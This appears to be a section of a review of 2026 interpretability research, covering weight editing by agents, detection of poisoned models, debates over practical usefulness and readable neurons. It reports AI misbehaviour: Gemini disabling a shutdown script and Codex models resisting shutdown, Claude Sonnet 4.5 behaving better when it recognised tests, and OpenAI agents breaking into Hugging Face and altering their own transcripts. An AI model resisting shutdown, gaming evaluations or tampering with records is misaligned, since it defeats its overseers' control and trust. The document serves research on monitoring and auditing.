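The edit also doesn't prove that Astra understood the model, because an agent can find a helpful edit by trial and error, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) edits weights with a fixed algorithm and no language model, both in ordinary models with up to 27 billion weights and in a much larger one that uses only some of its weights for each token. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), agents' edits performed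 about as well as fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the approach adds "legibility, not accuracy", because a person can read what an edit does from the weights. But the edits worked across different wordings of a task only when the agent knew in advance which wordings the test would use.

Broader tests suggest that such repairs are not yet dependable. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested agents on 42 tasks, using models that included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The agents could read small networks and write new ones that control simple systems, but they could not patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a hard one.

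Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, also tested whether Astra could spot tampering by reading weights without running any code. That ability could help someone check a downloaded model or LoRA adapter before installing it. In all 10 runs, Astra picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training. It picked out one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10 runs, and a malicious adapter in 23 of 32 cases. It never found what triggered the malicious behaviour or described the behaviour.

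## Surveys of the field and the dispute over its goals

Agents can speed up interpretability research, but people still choose its goals, and since late 2025 they have publicly disagreed about them. Teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have shifted from trying to explain whole networks to work that can be useful soon. A researcher at Goodfire thinks a full explanation may be closer than almost anyone had assumed. The dispute stems from a complaint that few people outside the field act on its findings.

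### How far others use the research

The direct evidence for that complaint is thin. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that interpretability papers are cited, but mostly for their ideas. Most of the citations don't credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates a model. But citations can only show influence on people who publish. An engineer who adds a probe to a company's harness has little reason to write a paper about it, and most of the production monitors that companies have described are newer than the study.

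At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Individual reviewers may have complained much less often. If three reviewers read each paper and judged independently, each would need to complain about only 8% of papers to produce this figure, because 1 − 0.92³ is about 0.22. But people who submit to this workshop have more reason than most to emphasize practical use, so papers elsewhere in the field would probably do worse.

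There is even less evidence about the engineers who might use the tools. Orgad and colleagues write that outsiders often lack the expertise these methods require, citing a 2023 study of machine learning practitioners by Ashtari and colleagues. They add that outsiders rarely adopt the methods, especially when simpler ones exist. They also cite 2025 work by Spillner and colleagues to suggest that explanations don't reliably help people do a task better. The 2023 study predates NLAs and nearly all the experiments on agents, so it can't show whether the newer tools are easier to use.

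A direct test would be to give an interpretability tool to some engineers and not to others, then compare what share of agent failures each group repaired. If engineers repaired 50% of failures without the tool and 60% with it, the study would need nearly 400 repair attempts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Measuring a probe's AUC takes far less work, which may be why researchers usually report that instead.

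### What would count as useful

Orgad and colleagues published their position paper in May 2026. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without those insights. The case of Opus 4.6 answering in Russian meets this condition, because the NLA explanations led Anthropic's researchers to suspect faulty training examples and then find them. Most of the changes Anthropic made after the PyPI incident do not meet it, because they didn't depend on activations.

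They place work on two scales, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low, and an exact recipe scores high. Validation is how well people have tested whether the action helps. The steering result on the web agent is very concrete but only partly validated, because nobody measured task completion.

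Orgad and colleagues blame the lack of practical impact partly on incentives. Reviewers accept papers that offer only a new method, and may dismiss a working application as "merely engineering". Researchers also tend to study small models and single next-token predictions, while an agent's mistake can stretch over many tokens and steps. Many compare interpretability methods only with one another, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". The findings are also often in a form that nobody else can use. For example, a developer who learns that layers 7 and 9 interact still doesn't know what to change.

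Under their checklist, researchers should name a specific problem, who would act on the result, and what action they would take. They should then carry out that action and measure its effect, using large models and real data. The result should also outperform prompting and fine-tuning and make sense to its intended users. Few of the studies of agents meet every requirement. The Rakuten monitor comes close, but its fine-tuned baseline did as well or better.

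The checklist could also undervalue work that proves useful only later. The two-head circuit that completes "Dursley" is an example of induction heads. Orgad and colleagues say the discovery of these heads influenced the design of Mamba, a later alternative to the transformer, and *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, lists similar cases. Nobody could have filled in the box for "concrete action" when researchers first described the circuit. Orgad and colleagues accept this and say that exploratory work should continue. Still, the discovery helped people designing new kinds of model, and gave engineers trying to fix an existing agent nothing they could apply directly.

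### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind's team had already moved towards practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up on complete reverse-engineering, which still seemed far out of reach, and now chooses problems relevant to making advanced AI safe. It checks progress with proxy tasks, objective tests that stand in for the real goal.

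One reason was the team's experience with SAEs. For much of 2024 it judged them by how closely they rebuilt activations from a few features. The error fell, but the team couldn't tell how low it needed to be or what lowering it would make possible. It learned far more by trying SAEs on actual tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods. Proxy tasks can mislead too. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

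Nanda and colleagues' main example of useful work comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than the plain vector. Nanda and colleagues raise the possibility that the vector itself provokes bad behaviour, but consider it unlikely. If they are right, steering made the audit informative again without anyone understanding the whole network.

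The team also tries the simplest method first, which sometimes means never looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown did, it always complied. This explanation may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

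Nanda and colleagues distinguish their approach from applied interpretability, where a present-day job, such as monitoring for misuse, is itself the goal. They use today's tasks mainly to find out which methods might work on future, more dangerous systems, so a method could meet their standard and still not help with the CarMax agent. Their advice to spend a few days on prompting, steering and probes before building anything complicated applies to both approaches.

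Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later, in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. It now puts more effort into work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research.

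Lindsey's reasons are more about what models now do than how to run a research team. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors that read only text will miss more, and activations will become more valuable even if the tools for reading them don't improve. Lindsey also points to the recent security incidents, in which investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking", although activations added little to the main findings.

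One commenter on the DeepMind team's post objected to the change, arguing that nobody can predict the practical value of the most important discoveries, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin limiting themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues agree that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and say their team is divided on how much of it to do. They argue that researchers already favour such work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field should probably do something practical. This depends on how the field divides its effort, which they admit is hard to judge. Nanda is pessimistic about the original goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarises this view as the belief that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

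The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different objection. Interpretability methods require the extra work of reading a model's internals, but the new approach compares them with methods that don't, so research survives if it beats the baseline, whether or not anyone learned something from it. The post cites NLAs as failing on both counts, because they can invent a model's thoughts and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation. An engineer choosing a tool should still make this comparison, since the extra work matters in practice. A research funder has more reason to worry about it, because a method that loses to prompting today might still teach people something that a later method needs.

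### The claim that neurons are already readable

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had previously worked on interpretability at OpenAI, published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It concerns the neurons that make up the feed-forward part of each layer. Roughly, a neuron reads the activation h, computes one number n, and adds a fixed direction d to the residual stream in proportion to it:

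n = f(u·h)

contribution = n × d

Here u and d are lists of the neuron's weights, and f is a simple function. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and most researchers concluded that networks pack concepts into neurons arbitrarily, so they turned to SAEs. If the neurons are readable as they are, nobody needs to collect terabytes of activations to train a dictionary. Neurons also account for a feed-forward layer's output exactly, unlike an SAE.

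Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron in a language model responds to "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation, meaning that a neuron's original function extends to related ones during training.

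The table gives the main figures. A neuron's pole is one of its two sides, positive or negative, which can have different meanings.

| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Share of 307,200 neurons they could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Share of 500 random neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Share of poles with one main job | about 90% |
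| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Share of poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Share of poles not yet explained | 2 to 4% |

The main doubt about the 70% is who decides that a neuron has one meaning. Sampling error matters less, since with a sample of 500 chance could move the figure by only about four points either way. The tools improved between 2023 and 2026, but the standard may also have become easier to meet, and the 90% comes from a different model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata describes the Qwen audit as preliminary, with a technical paper to follow.

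Goodfire reports other evidence in a companion post, summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). In a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that the model's output for any token depends mostly on a small share of its neurons.

However, a small average increase in loss can include large increases on a few tokens. If the loss is 2.0 per token, a 2.9% increase adds 0.058. Spread evenly, that makes the right next token about 6% less likely. If the whole increase fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on those tokens would rise by 5.8, making the right token about 330 times less likely. For an agent, the important tokens are often rare, such as the selector of a particular button.

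Like Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found neurons useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they had reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so tracing a computation through neurons doesn't involve more parts. They used this to build an automated method for tracing circuits. But a circuit with few neurons could still be hard to interpret.

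Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its example neurons still seem to him to have more than one. This matters for the "do it yourself" neuron, where the label "iy" would correctly describe the neuron's origin but fail to predict one of the phrases that activate it. People can also find a common theme in almost any set of examples if they look long enough. Testing the label on new texts, as InterpAgent does, guards against this.

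testingthewaters raises a related problem with the choice of texts. The explanations would be more convincing if they held up on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An agent's input often belongs to the last group, since the list of valid actions exists only in the prompt. testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

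Goodfire gains commercially if people believe the optimistic view. OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with the company in the months before November 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI's interest suggests that the work will get the money for a larger test, but it is not evidence that the claim is true.

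### From readable neurons to explained failures

*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes the hope that, if Cammarata is right, engineers could find out exactly why a model did something strange and switch off the parts that make it cheat. The essay also warns that he might be right about neurons and wrong about what follows from that. A label describes one neuron, but a failure involves the whole network, so the claim that engineers could explain and fix failures this way needs its own evidence.

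The number of neurons is one obstacle. If GPT-2 XL kept the strongest 8% of its neuron activations, as in Goodfire's pruning test, about 24,600 neurons would remain for each token. Reading their labels at five seconds each would take 34 hours per token. Attribution methods like the one Arora and colleagues built can shorten the list to the neurons that most affected a particular output, and an AI agent can read the labels faster than a person.

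The neurons on the shorter list would still have to be among the readable ones. If a failure depends on 20 neurons and each has an independent 90% chance of having one clear job, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or 12%. Counting neurons with two related jobs as readable raises the chance for each neuron to about 97% and the chance for all 20 to 54%. In reply to this sort of calculation, Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, where each solved entry limits what the others can be, so the last few neurons should be easier to explain than the first. That is plausible, but the essay's figures don't test it.

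Neurons are harder to assess in combination. Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could be harmless alone but part of a dangerous plan when active together with a neuron for socks. Among 24,600 neurons there are about 300 million pairs, too many to check them all, and correct labels for both neurons would not reveal what the pair does. Cammarata, by contrast, expects deception to consist of many small parts that a single probe for "deception" would blur together, and he thinks it may be easier to map the whole network first and look for deception afterwards. Both arguments imply that a label on one neuron is not enough to determine whether a model is deceiving anyone.

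Readable parts can leave a model's behavior unexplained, as with the web agent. The logit lens had already found readable words before the agent invented an action, but the cause remained unknown. The audit counted neurons, which belong to the feed-forward part of the model, whereas attention brings the list's contents to the point where the model writes its selector. Clear neuron labels might therefore describe the model's plan more precisely without explaining the error, if the error arose in attention.

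An engineer could test the inference on this agent. They would use neurons to explain some of the invented actions, write down what the explanation predicts for websites the agent hasn't visited, and compare those predictions with the predictions of a language model that reads only the prompt. If the engineer could also use the explanation to find a change to the page summary that prevented the failures, it would meet Orgad and colleagues' definition. The shutdown experiment with Gemini met a similar standard without analysing neurons, because the researchers predicted that a clearer prompt would change the behaviour and it did.

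Sometimes nobody can examine a model's neurons. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reviews the reports on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He attributes this partly to how new the tools are, and quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques struggle with long, complex tasks of this kind.

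The agents had also tried to edit their own transcripts, and METR found small successful changes in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These changes would have misled even an investigator with access to the model, because running an altered transcript through it produces activations for the altered text, which may differ from those the agent had when it acted. An investigator could recover the original activations only if someone had saved them during the run, or had kept both the model and an unaltered copy of its input.
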